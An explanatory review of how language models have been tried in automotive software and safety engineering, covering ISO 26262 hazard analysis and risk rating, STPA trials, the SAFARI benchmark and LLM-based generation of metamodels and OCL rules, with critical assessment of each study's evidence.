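# Language Models in Automotive Engineering and Software Development: What Has Been Tried and What It Showed

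## How vehicle software is built and checked, and where language models enter

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People use LLMs to read and write ordinary language and code. Since 2023, carmakers, their suppliers and universities have tried them for vehicle hazard analysis, requirements, documentation, coding, testing and fault diagnosis. The users in these trials are engineers and technicians. Models that drive the car are a separate subject.

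Much of this work is reading and writing documents. A requirement is a statement of something that the vehicle, or one of its parts, must do. Even an average-sized vehicle has to meet hundreds of thousands of requirements, according to *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025). *Test Case Specification Techniques and System Testing Tools in the Automotive Industry* (Zyberaj, Hirmer and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Mercedes-Benz, found that engineers write most requirements in ordinary language, with gaps and ambiguities.

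The software runs on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that control parts such as the engine, brakes and airbags. Zyberaj and colleagues put the number at a hundred or more per vehicle. ECUs exchange signals over shared links, the best known being the Controller Area Network (CAN). An ECU sends a short message containing a number that identifies the message and, in classic CAN, at most eight bytes of data. Every other ECU on the link can read it. For example, the engine ECU may send the engine speed to the gearbox and the dashboard. The message doesn't include the meaning of its bytes, so engineers keep the names, positions and scaling of the signals in a separate file. Code written by a language model can look sensible but refer to a signal that is not in that file, which is one form of hallucination (false or unsupported model output that reads as plausible) in vehicle code.

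### The V-model and the test rig

Carmakers commonly follow the V-model to take an electronic control unit (ECU) from requirements to finished product. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, describes the V-model as an extension of the older waterfall process that pairs each development phase with a test phase.

On the left arm of the V, engineers state what a vehicle function must do, turn that into system requirements, divide the system among ECUs and write requirements for the software on each. They then design the software architecture and its units, each typically a single function in the code. They write the code at the tip of the V. The right arm covers the same levels in reverse order. Unit tests check each unit against its design, integration tests check that the units work together as specified in the architecture, and tests of the complete embedded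 software check it against the software requirements. Engineers then test the system and, finally, the whole vehicle.

A unit test can catch a coding mistake the same day, but a wrong requirement can go unnoticed for much longer. Requirements are at the top of the V-model's left arm, and the test most likely to expose an error in them is at the top of the right arm, near the end of the project.

Much of the later testing uses hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) rigs, which connect a real ECU to a computer that simulates the rest of the vehicle in real time. The computer supplies sensor signals and reads the ECU's commands, so testers can simulate a broken sensor or an icy road without risking a car. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the code on an ordinary computer, without an ECU. HIL testing dates back to at least 1999, when *Automation of ECU Software Development* described control software for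 a gasoline engine running on its target hardware against a simulated vehicle. Zyberaj and colleagues report that the cost and effort of building accurate rigs delay testing until late in the project. Rigs that join several ECUs are even harder to build because some of the ECUs may be unfinished.

The work is also split between companies. The carmaker typically specifies a function and integrates the parts, while a first-tier supplier develops the ECU and its software and buys components from suppliers further down. Each company protects its intellectual property, so the carmaker may receive an ECU as a black box, and a tester may be unable to open the documents that a specification refers to. In one survey that Zyberaj and colleagues cite, testers described designing tests from outdated requirements, with signal placeholders that they had to replace later. An LLM given the same incomplete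 documents lacks the same information. Petrovic and colleagues also expect non-disclosure agreements to lead companies to prefer smaller models that run on their own machines.

### ISO 26262 and the safety rating

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The first edition appeared in 2011 and the second in December 2018. The standard covers injury to people, but not damage to the car or whether the intended behaviour was a good idea.

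Manufacturers have a legal reason to follow ISO 26262, although it is not a law. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that a manufacturer in the European Union is liable for defects even without fault. Germany makes an exception if the manufacturer can prove that the state of technology at delivery did not allow it to avoid or recognise the defect. Lawyers largely use ISO 26262 to establish what that state of technology was.

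For software, the standard governs the process as much as the product. ISO (2018) sets requirements for each step, from software safety requirements through architecture, unit design and code to the testing of the embedded software. Schildbach explains that this is because hardware fails at random, at rates engineers can estimate, while software errors are systematic. They come from a wrong requirement or a coding bug, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. Having independent teams each write the program does not reliably help, since both versions are likely to contain the same errors, and nobody can test software exhaustively. Confidence in software therefore has to come largely from how it was developed, so putting an LLM into the process changes the safety evidence even when the resulting code is correct. The standard already has a procedure for rating how much evidence a software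 tool needs before engineers may rely on its output. That procedure is in part 8, on supporting processes, and ISO (2026) opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft third edition of that part on 14 October 2026.

Safety work begins before any code exists. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) divides the concept phase into a definition of the item (the function under study), a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and a functional safety concept. In the HARA, engineers list the ways the item could malfunction, combine each malfunction with driving situations to identify hazardous events, and give each event three ratings.

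| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Most drivers can control it |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
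| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often a car is in situations where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs. The three ratings together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). The standard gives the levels in a table, but a common shortcut, which Schildbach uses, is to add the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or any class of 0, gives QM (quality management), for which ordinary engineering practice is enough.

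Suppose the brakes fail on all four wheels at speed. People may die (S3), cars travel at speed all the time (E4), and the driver can do very little (C3). The sum is 10, so the event is ASIL D. Now suppose the button that switches off cruise control stops working. A crash could still kill (S3) and the situation is just as common (E4), but almost any driver will press the brake pedal, which still overrides cruise control (C1). The sum is 8, so the event is ASIL B.

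An analyst who judged the second case slightly harder to control, and rated it C2, would arrive at ASIL C. The classes are defined in words that leave room for such disagreement, so it is hard to establish a "correct" rating to compare a model's answer with. Engineers write a safety goal for each hazardous event, derive safety requirements from the goal, and assign those to hardware and software. At each step, the result inherits the highest ASIL among the items it is based on. Engineers may lower the level by splitting a requirement between redundant and sufficiently independent elements. Otherwise, one wrong judgement about drivers in the initial rating determines the level of rigour required for the code.

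### Traceability, MISRA C and AUTOSAR

In safety-critical vehicle software, developers review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards before committing it, according to *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Amazon Web Services and the supplier AUMOVIO. The paper gives the example of a function that validates engine data. Requirement REQ_ENG_001, whose text is stored in a requirements database, requires engine speed to stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. A comment above the function cites the requirement's identifier and the safety level, ASIL D. The line of code that rejects speeds outside the range also includes the identifier.

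The link between a requirement and its code gives a reviewer something to judge the code against. Without it, the reviewer can see that the function rejects 6,001 revolutions but cannot tell whether it should. The link also helps engineers find the code and tests that depend on the limit if it changes to 6,500. Code with no requirement behind it is suspect because tests of the requirements may not exercise it. An LLM creates such code when it adds a helpful check that no requirement calls for.

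MISRA C, a rule set that restricts the C programming language for critical software, also includes a directive that all code shall be traceable to documented requirements, as listed in its *Appendix A Summary of guidelines*. A sister set covers C++. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, MISRA C began when Ford and Land Rover noticed that they were writing separate guidelines for the same purpose. The first version appeared in 1998, and MISRA lists the March 2025 version as current. Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools, counts 224 guidelines in it.

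Most of these rules forbid things that C allows. For example, a pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and C programmers often check whether it is null, meaning that it points to nothing, by writing the pointer alone as a condition. The 2025 version explicitly forbids that shorthand, so the programmer must write out the comparison with null. Software can check many of the rules automatically. But a function that rejected every engine speed above 5,000 could satisfy all of them and still break REQ_ENG_001, so conformance with MISRA C is no evidence that the code meets its requirements.

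AUTOSAR is an industry standard for layered software architecture, with associated coding guidelines. Zyberaj and colleagues describe three layers in its Classic Platform: the application, a runtime environment beneath it, and basic software that deals with the hardware. Application code reaches other components and the hardware through standard interfaces, which are meant to let software from different suppliers work together. A newer Adaptive Platform offers more flexible interfaces for complex applications. Zinovyeva and colleagues explain that generating this code is difficult because each company also has its own interface conventions, and general-purpose models were trained on little code of this kind.

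### Code generation before language models

Programs have been writing vehicle code for decades. Zinovyeva and colleagues date rule-based generation to the late 1980s and 1990s. An engineer draws a control algorithm as a block diagram, simulates it, and then runs a generator that translates the blocks into C by fixed rules. *Automatic Generation of Production Quality Code for ECUs* (Hanselmann, Kiffmeier and colleagues, 1999) presented such a generator and reported benchmarks in which its code was at least as efficient as typical handwritten code. Zyberaj and colleagues repeat one estimate from 2021 that generators could produce up to 80% of automotive software from such diagrams. MISRA has a separate family of guidelines for automatic code generation. Its introductory document dates from 2007 and was extensively revised in 2025.

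These generators are predictable. Rustemeier, Ridder and Engel (2019) write in *Happy birthday, TargetLink*, an anniversary piece from the maker of one such generator, that with unchanged settings "the same model always delivers the same code". A block diagram is already exact, because the engineer who drew it has settled what the requirement left open. LLMs introduce code generation from ordinary language. An LLM fills any gaps in the text with likely continuations, and two runs on the same text may produce different programs.

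### Where language models enter

A prompt is the text a user gives an LLM. For the engine-speed function, a prompt might contain the requirement, the function's name and inputs, and an instruction to write the body in C. The model has no access to the company's other documents unless somebody supplies them.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies them automatically. Petrovic and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, before any question is asked, software loads the documents, splits them into chunks and stores the chunks in a searchable index. In the second, when a user asks a question, the software fetches the most relevant chunks and passes them to the model with the question. If the search misses the right chunk, the model answers without it.

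Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples from one task or company. Zinovyeva and colleagues, for example, built a dataset of more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, each with the context a developer would consult, and trained a model to reproduce the human implementation. An agent is an LLM that chooses and runs tools over several steps to finish a task. It might write a function, run a rule checker, read the reported violations and revise the code.

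*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) identifies possible uses throughout the V-model, but does not show that they work: deriving requirements and detecting contradictions between them, linking design documents, generating test cases, interpreting results and updating manuals. In the workflow that Petrovic and colleagues distil from the literature, an LLM first turns the requirements into a formal model that other software can check for completeness and compliance, instead of going directly from text to code. Code for a simulator comes next, and code for the target hardware only after that, usually with a human expert reviewing the results. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic, 2026) describes a similar tool chain from Munich that runs from specifications to executable code, with software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests of functions that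 control the vehicle's forward motion.

### How studies score the models

Many studies ask a model to sort items into classes, and the obvious score is accuracy, the share of items that it labels correctly. Accuracy misleads when one class is much more common than the others. Two other measures look at one class at a time. For ASIL D, precision is the share of events labelled D that really are D. Recall is the share of real D events that the model labelled D. The F1 score combines them:

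F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

A useless model that labels every hazardous event QM is 90% accurate on a set of 100 events, of which 90 are QM and 10 are ASIL D. For QM, its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. For ASIL D, its F1 is 0 because it finds none of the events. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 0.47. But macro-F1 ignores the order of the classes, so labelling a D event as C counts as the same kind of error as labelling it QM, even though labelling it QM removes every ISO 26262 safety measure.

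For generated code, a common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task and three pass. Then pass@1 is 0.30. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten programs, 21 contain only failures, so the same model's pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The higher figure is useful to an engineer whose tests are good enough to identify a working program among the five, and writing those tests is a large part of the work in vehicle software.

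## Hazard analysis and risk rating, from the first trials of 2023 to an industrial benchmark

Hazard analysis starts with engineers asking what could go wrong, and their answers depend on their experience, attention and imagination. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Diemert and Weber (2023) proposed using it as a source of extra suggestions in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* In this approach, which they called co-hazard analysis, the model offers lines of inquiry and a human analyst decides which to pursue. The model doesn't always have to be right, because a wrong answer may still expose an assumption that nobody wrote down.

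They tried the idea with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that covers accidents in which no part has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. For every command, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, gives it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late. The harmful cases are called unsafe control actions. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe control actions could occur. People want to automate this work because a system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions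 and 320 loss scenarios.

Diemert and Weber used short template sentences to describe a water heater to ChatGPT, covering its controller, heater, tank and thermometer. They defined the dangerous event as water leaving the tank above 90 °C, then asked 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could cause that event. Two more complicated versions of the system added valves and a second feedback loop.

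The two researchers marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Of the 78 answers, 50 contained something correct and useful, but only a little over a third of all the words were marked that way. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 17% and then 36% for the most complicated one. In one answer, ChatGPT correctly said that an inflow valve opening too early would not cause overheating, but wrongly added that the valve has no effect on the temperature of the outgoing water, when cold water flowing in cools the tank.

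Nobody ran the same analysis without ChatGPT, so the experiment shows that the answers contained usable material, but not that ChatGPT improved the analysis. The people who proposed the method also graded the answers, and they measured their agreement only after discussing their marks. The decline with complexity is more worrying for carmakers, because even the most complicated of these heaters is far simpler than a vehicle function.

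### Later trials of STPA

A month later, in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues moved from water heaters to cars, using ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency braking (AEB). Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise the results as unreliable without human intervention.

Their own results two years later look much better. They gave GPT-4o an image of the control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of the control actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful.

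The 98% for scenarios includes some about hazards from unrelated systems. The list of hazards in the prompt came from the method's handbook and included examples from other systems, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. GPT-4o wrote 22 of its 50 scenarios about these hazards, and the annotators approved all 22, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues define a scenario as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system under analysis. Excluding those 22 scenarios leaves 27 approved ones. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook's example in training, because the handbook is public.

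*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compares models from several vendors on emergency braking and finds that they differ in how much they list but agree on the substance. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, listed eight losses, from fatal collisions to warranty claims for worn brakes. Models trained on much the same public text can all miss the same hazard, and a lot of public text covers emergency braking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

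### Automating the whole analysis

Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, checked how much this familiarity matters. The team, from Volvo Cars, the automated-driving company Zenseact and two universities in Gothenburg, asked a GPT model to analyse two functions without describing either. The hazards it listed for emergency braking were at the right level of abstraction. Its results were incorrect for a newer function that steers around an obstacle and has less public documentation. The team concluded that tests on well-known functions may overstate a model's ability, and used the steering function for the rest of the first trial.

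The researchers aimed to automate the HARA from end to end. An engineer supplies the item definition, and a chain of GPT-4 prompts produces a table of hazardous events and safety goals. The researchers had to supply definitions of basic terms such as "hazard" and "severity" because the model's own were wrong or too general. They used ordinary code for some steps, such as pairing each malfunction with each scenario, which only requires completeness and which a script can do without the risk of hallucination.

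Nine safety engineers from three companies, each with at least five years' experience, reviewed 20 of the resulting hazardous events against a checklist drawn from ISO 26262. They didn't know that a model had done the work. They returned 71 comments. One reviewer noticed that the reasoning about severity treated a truck described in the scenario as "approaching from the left" as a large stationary object. Several complained that safety goals repeated one another, which happened because the model wrote each goal in a separate conversation.

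Another objection was that the scenarios were too detailed, which can change the safety rating. Cars often meet oncoming trucks, but much less often on a wet bend at dusk. An analyst who splits one common situation into many narrow ones can give each a low exposure class, which lowers the safety rating even though the danger on the road is the same.

The reviewers disagreed most about whether the analysis had found all the relevant hazardous events and whether it had formulated them correctly. Two of the nine gave the lowest mark on each question. One of them admitted that finding scenarios is a craft with no systematic method yet. When the researchers revealed that a model had produced the analysis, one of the harshest reviewers said "We can't rely on it" but was willing to accept it as a guide.

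For a second trial, the researchers used a version of GPT-4 inside the company they were studying, added its detailed internal procedures to the prompts and chose an unpublished function that the company's engineers had already analysed. They also had the model search the existing safety goals before writing new ones, to reduce the repetition. Four engineers from the responsible team tried the tool with their own failure modes and scenarios, in sessions of one to two hours. They found that the safety goals were generally structured properly, but some were irrelevant and others covered only part of the hazard. One engineer preferred too many suggestions to too few, because people can discard bad suggestions but may never notice that one is missing. The researchers therefore left the filtering to people, which gave them more to read.

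The study was careful by the standards of the field, with blinded reviewers and an unfamiliar function, but it doesn't establish how well the model rates risk. The checklist covered whether the severity ratings matched their reasons, but not exposure, controllability or the resulting safety level. The claim that the tool takes a day for work that takes people months leaves out the time for expert review, and the researchers did not time a team doing the same job by hand.

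*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, October 2024) compared two groups of four safety engineers on the same task, a HARA for emergency braking. One group worked by hand, and the other used a generative AI tool that proposed functions, malfunctions, scenarios, ratings and safety goals, with an engineer correcting each step. The manual group took 100 hours and covered 80% of the hazards, while the group with the tool took 20 hours and covered 100%.

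The time saving is plausible, but with only one group on each side, it could partly reflect who was in which group. The coverage figures are harder to accept. Abbaspour and colleagues do not identify an independent list of hazards against which 100% coverage could be measured, and their tables list braking that stops too late as a malfunction but include no hazardous scenario for it. Perhaps the engineers considered it harmless, but they do not say.

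The ratings are also open to question, and nobody outside the group checked them. The analysis assigns ASIL D to a failure to detect an obstacle, which implies that the situation is difficult or impossible for the driver to control. One can argue that the driver still has control because the brake pedal works, or that a driver who needs emergency braking has already failed to use it.

### Proposing ratings and dividing the work among agents

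In *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE describes its tool LASAR, which keeps an engineer involved in every decision. A language model first sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the engineer checks the sorting. For each remaining situation, the model proposes classes for severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and real-world examples. The engineer accepts or changes the classes, and the tool fills in the table.

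Hillen, Helten and Reich (2024) report in *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* that engineers in a case study benefited from the proposals and the reasoning behind them, but that model output is not yet reliable enough for safety documents without human review and approval. Fraunhofer IESE, which is advertising the tool to companies, adds that engineers felt more confident in the quality of the result. It gives no measurement of that quality, and a fluent argument for a wrong class could also make engineers more confident.

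Raeisdanaei and colleagues doubt that language models can reason about severity as LASAR requires. They see more promise in asking the models what can go wrong, a question better suited to a system prone to hallucination. They consider questions about controllability poorly suited to such a system.

*Aegis* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides the job among several agents, all running on Alibaba's model Qwen-Max. One agent acts as a functional safety manager, analysing the hazards and writing safety requirements, and another writes test cases. A larger version adds an expert agent that criticises the manager's work, and the fullest version, Aegis-Max, also consults standards and revises its own output. Each run produces 20 safety requirements with matching tests, again for emergency braking.

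GPT-4o graded the results, as did a team of functional safety managers with more than five years' experience, who didn't know which system had produced each result. Both placed Aegis-Max above a single GPT-4o working from the same documents and prompts. Having GPT-4o grade its own work is less of a problem than usual, since any bias towards its own output would have counted against Aegis. A bigger problem is that the human graders also suggested improvements to the prompts, so later versions of Aegis may have been fitted to their preferences. They also compared more than five Aegis results with only one from GPT-4o. The scores are overall marks for requirements and tests, so they don't measure how often the system assigned the right ASIL.

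### SAFARI and the hazard narratives

In September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *SAFARI*, provided a large set of industrial cases with expert ratings to compare against, which these studies had lacked. They collected 3,000 cases from the HARA workshops of several automotive projects and removed the identifying details. In every case the car produces drive force or torque that it should not, but the circumstances vary, including the manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users. A model therefore cannot tell the cases apart by the malfunction and has to judge the situation.

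The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, the model describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. In the second, it rates exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the ASIL through a lookup table. It also writes a safety goal and estimates the fault tolerant time interval, which is roughly how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 cases, using two kinds of prompt with each model, for a total of 18 set-ups. The few-shot prompt contained three solved cases from the training portion of the data. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same cases and also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

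The researchers graded the written answers with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another's output. Qwen3.6-Max received the scenario, the engineers' text and the model's text, and gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1. To check the judge, they asked certified engineers to grade 180 outputs. The rank correlation between judge and engineers ranged from 0.81 for the logic of the hazardous event to 0.95 for safety goals. Because two of the nine models also belong to the Qwen family, the researchers repeated the check on those models' outputs with GPT-5.5 as judge. The correlations with the engineers' marks differed by at most 0.027.

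In Wu and colleagues' tests, models scored well on identifying who is at risk but poorly on describing hazardous events, though the paper concludes that they generally do well at both. On persons at risk, most set-ups scored above 0.9 and one reached 1.000, but much of the answer could be copied from the input, which names the other road user and states whether the car has a driver. On the hazardous event, meaning the causal chain from malfunction to accident in that particular scenario, the best score of all 18 set-ups was 0.200, or 1.8 marks out of 5 if the rescaling is linear.

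The grading may partly explain such a low score. In one example, the engineers wrote that the car unexpectedly produces drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and rear-ends the vehicle ahead. Wu and colleagues count this as an omission of context, which is fair for the missing distance. But the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, so unless the full record did, the model did not have that information. The check on the judge doesn't show whether the grading was too harsh, because correlation measures whether two graders rank answers alike. A judge that scored every answer one point lower than the engineers did would still correlate perfectly with them.

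### How well the models rate risk

The models did badly on the ratings, which have definite answers. GPT-5.5 with the few-shot prompt had the best macro-F1 for ASIL, 0.261, and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. Macro-F1 gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. Qwen3.5-122B with chain-of-thought had the best accuracy, 53.3%, and a macro-F1 of 0.247.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that rates hazards without a language model. It assigns the highest severity class whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. Exposure depends on the type of road and drops by one class in bad weather or poor visibility. Controllability is C2 if the car has no driver or the other party is within a safe distance, and C0 otherwise. The table gives the program's macro-F1 beside the best model's.

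| Rating | Best model | Simple program | Set-ups the program beat, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0.113 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 0.444 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 0.171 | 5 |

All nine set-ups with chain-of-thought were among the 13 that lost on controllability. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had singled out controllability as a poor fit for language models, and these results support that judgement.

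In one of the paper's examples, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h towards an urban junction while a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose E4 for exposure, S3 for severity and C1 for controllability, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. The model gave the same classes for exposure and severity but C3 for controllability. That difference alone raises the sum to 10 and the level to ASIL D. Even at a steady 40 km/h, the car would need about three seconds to cover the distance, so the driver has a realistic chance to react. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model based its rating on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the chance of avoiding it.

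That error would create unnecessary work for the company. Wrongly rating a dangerous event QM is worse, because the company then omits the safety measures. With few-shot prompts, the nine models together gave a QM rating to 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C. With chain-of-thought prompts, the share rose to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the benchmark, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

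Chain-of-thought lowered the ASIL macro-F1 of seven of the nine models but raised the accuracy of at least six. The cases are heavily skewed towards QM, so choosing QM more often raises accuracy. A company that picked its set-up by accuracy would therefore have picked one with chain-of-thought. Wu and colleagues pool the false QM ratings across all nine models, so a reader cannot tell which model is the safest choice. Chain-of-thought did reduce the average error of eight models on the fault tolerant time interval.

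Wu and colleagues did not have engineers take the test from the short descriptions the models were given, so there is no human score to compare with 0.261. Participants in the original workshops may have known things about the vehicle that the fields leave out. Two engineers reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest. This suggests the labels are fairly reliable, but the figure covers all the fields together. Agreement on controllability alone could be lower, and some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible judgements.

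The results also apply to only one malfunction, and loss of braking or steering might be easier or harder to rate. The benchmark has no ASIL D cases, so it cannot measure how often a model underrates the most dangerous events. Newer models have superseded several of the nine, including GPT-5.5, and may do better. Wu and colleagues have published the dataset, so others can test the newer models on it, but later models may have trained on it.

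## Turning written requirements into models that software can check

The safety goals from a hazard analysis are among the hundreds of thousands of requirements that a vehicle has to meet, most of them written in ordinary language. A mistake in a requirement passes into the design, the code and the tests, and becomes more expensive to fix at each stage. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a correction costs about eight times as much during design as during the requirements phase, and about 100 times as much during integration and testing.

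Conventional software can check a structured description of a vehicle for contradictions or a missing sensor, but it cannot do this with ordinary prose. Since 2024, researchers at the Technical University of Munich have used language models to turn written requirements into such descriptions, and to turn regulations and reference designs into formal rules. A conventional program then tests the description against the rules before anyone generates code. This program gives the same answer every time and cannot hallucinate, so the main concern is errors the language model makes in translation.

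### From a sentence to a violation

The approach starts with a metamodel, a schema of the component types a system may contain, their properties and the possible relations between them. A model instance describes one system in those terms. Rules in the Object Constraint Language (OCL) add conditions that the schema alone cannot express.

In a 2024 example from *Generative AI for OCL Constraint Generation*, by Pan, Zolfaghari and colleagues, a central vehicle computer runs many applications on the same chip. Engineers separate applications with different safety levels by putting them in different virtual machines, software partitions that each behave like a separate computer. In the metamodel, a processor has cores, a core can belong to a virtual machine, and a virtual machine hosts applications. Each virtual machine has a safety level, and each processor has a turbo boost setting, which raises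 its speed for short periods and makes its timing harder to predict.

One requirement is that turbo boost must be off on any processor whose cores serve a safety-critical virtual machine, meaning one with a safety level above 0. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, turned this into a rule that applies to every processor. Without its type labels, the body of the rule is:

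`self.core->forAll(c | c.vm->exists(v | v.safetyLevel > 0) implies not self.turboBoost)`

The rule requires turbo boost to be off if any core of the processor has a virtual machine with a safety level above 0. The researchers built a small instance that deliberately broke this rule. It had one four-core processor with turbo boost on, and core 0 belonged to a virtual machine with safety level 1. The modelling tool Eclipse reported the violation, and an engineer could have corrected the setting before any code existed.

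*Synergy of Large Language Model and Model Driven Engineering for Automated Development* (Petrovic, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the pipeline, which used ChatGPT for both translations. An expert types requirements into a form, and ChatGPT receives them in a prompt with a handmade metamodel and generates an instance of the metamodel. ChatGPT then generates OCL rules from a second prompt, which combines the metamodel with reference requirements or part of an ISO standard. If the instance breaks a rule, the tool stops and alerts the user. Otherwise, it generates code. The researchers used mock requirements, because manufacturers worry about making theirs public, and reported no accuracy figures.

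One of their examples also shows how a translation can go wrong. The source text gives an example sensor configuration for highway driving of six cameras, two lidars and five radars. The resulting rules require exactly those numbers, so a car with a seventh camera would fail them.

### Building the metamodel and the instance

Making a metamodel by hand takes time and expertise. In 2025 the Munich group tried using GPT-4o and a small DeepSeek model to do it, adding requirements from a carmaker's document step by step to extend the metamodel. Petrovic describes a later version that also reads engineering diagrams. It outputs PlantUML, a text notation that software can draw as a diagram, so engineers can inspect and correct the result. A conventional program then converts the text to Ecore, the Eclipse format for metamodels, because smaller models have difficulty with Ecore's syntax. Petrovic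 gives no error rate for metamodel generation, which is a gap in the evidence because instances and rules can only use component types that the metamodel includes.

In *LLM-enabled Instance Model Generation*, Pan, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on the next step, using 24 cases. Each case had a metamodel, a written description of a system and a handmade reference instance. The metamodels came from public projects. ChatGPT drafted the descriptions and experts revised them.

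At first, the models wrote each instance directly in XMI, Eclipse's file format for instances, which nests objects inside one another and surrounds them with tags. Most of the files were unusable. A common fault was a wrong or missing schema declaration. The researchers fixed these by hand, which made about half of the files from the three larger models valid.

They then had the language models write in an easier format, a flat list that gives each object's identifier, type, properties and links. A conventional compiler checked every entry against the metamodel and built the XMI file. The table shows precision and recall for the version with the compiler, measured over the elements of each instance.

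| Model | Valid files, written directly | Valid after manual repair | Valid with compiler | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 59% | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| o1-preview | 8% | 46% | 100% | 91% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 46% | 100% | 84% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 74% | 74% |

The 100% validity rate follows from the design, because the compiler writes only what the metamodel allows and logs the rest for an expert. Precision and recall are more informative. With Llama 3.1 8B, the file was always valid, but on average it lacked about a quarter of the required content, and about a quarter of the generated content did not belong. The 70B version produced nearly as much of the required content as GPT-4o, but also more content that did not belong.

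Real requirements are probably harder to model than the descriptions in this test, because a carmaker's specification leaves gaps that somebody has to fill. The test descriptions spelled out the objects and their relations, and the prompt instructed the language models not to infer anything.

File formats still caused problems in 2026. Petrovic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain*, used language models to convert instances between the formats of different modelling tools. They tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-122B, which can run on a company's own machines. Each language model received a validator's error messages and retried until the result was valid. Petrovic and colleagues report that both preserved the meaning in every case and always produced correct Ecore files. For SysML v2, a newer language for systems engineering,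 only 40% to 80% of the results had correct syntax.

### Writing the rules

Pan and colleagues collected 1,054 OCL rules from public software projects and kept the 369 that loaded correctly, which covered 52 metamodels. The projects had no matching sentences in ordinary language, so GPT-4 Turbo wrote one for each rule. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 295 of the pairs and tested it on the other 74. Fine-tuning raised the share of Llama's generated rules that loaded without error from 39% to 73%, compared with 76% for GPT-4 Turbo and 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers chose a small model to keep company data in-house, although they used an OpenAI model to search for the relevant parts of each metamodel.

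A rule that loads can still have the wrong meaning. The study measured meaning by converting the generated and original rules into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. The fine-tuned model scored higher than both commercial ones. This is a weak test because replacing "at most" with "at least" reverses a rule but changes only one symbol, so the two versions may still score as similar.

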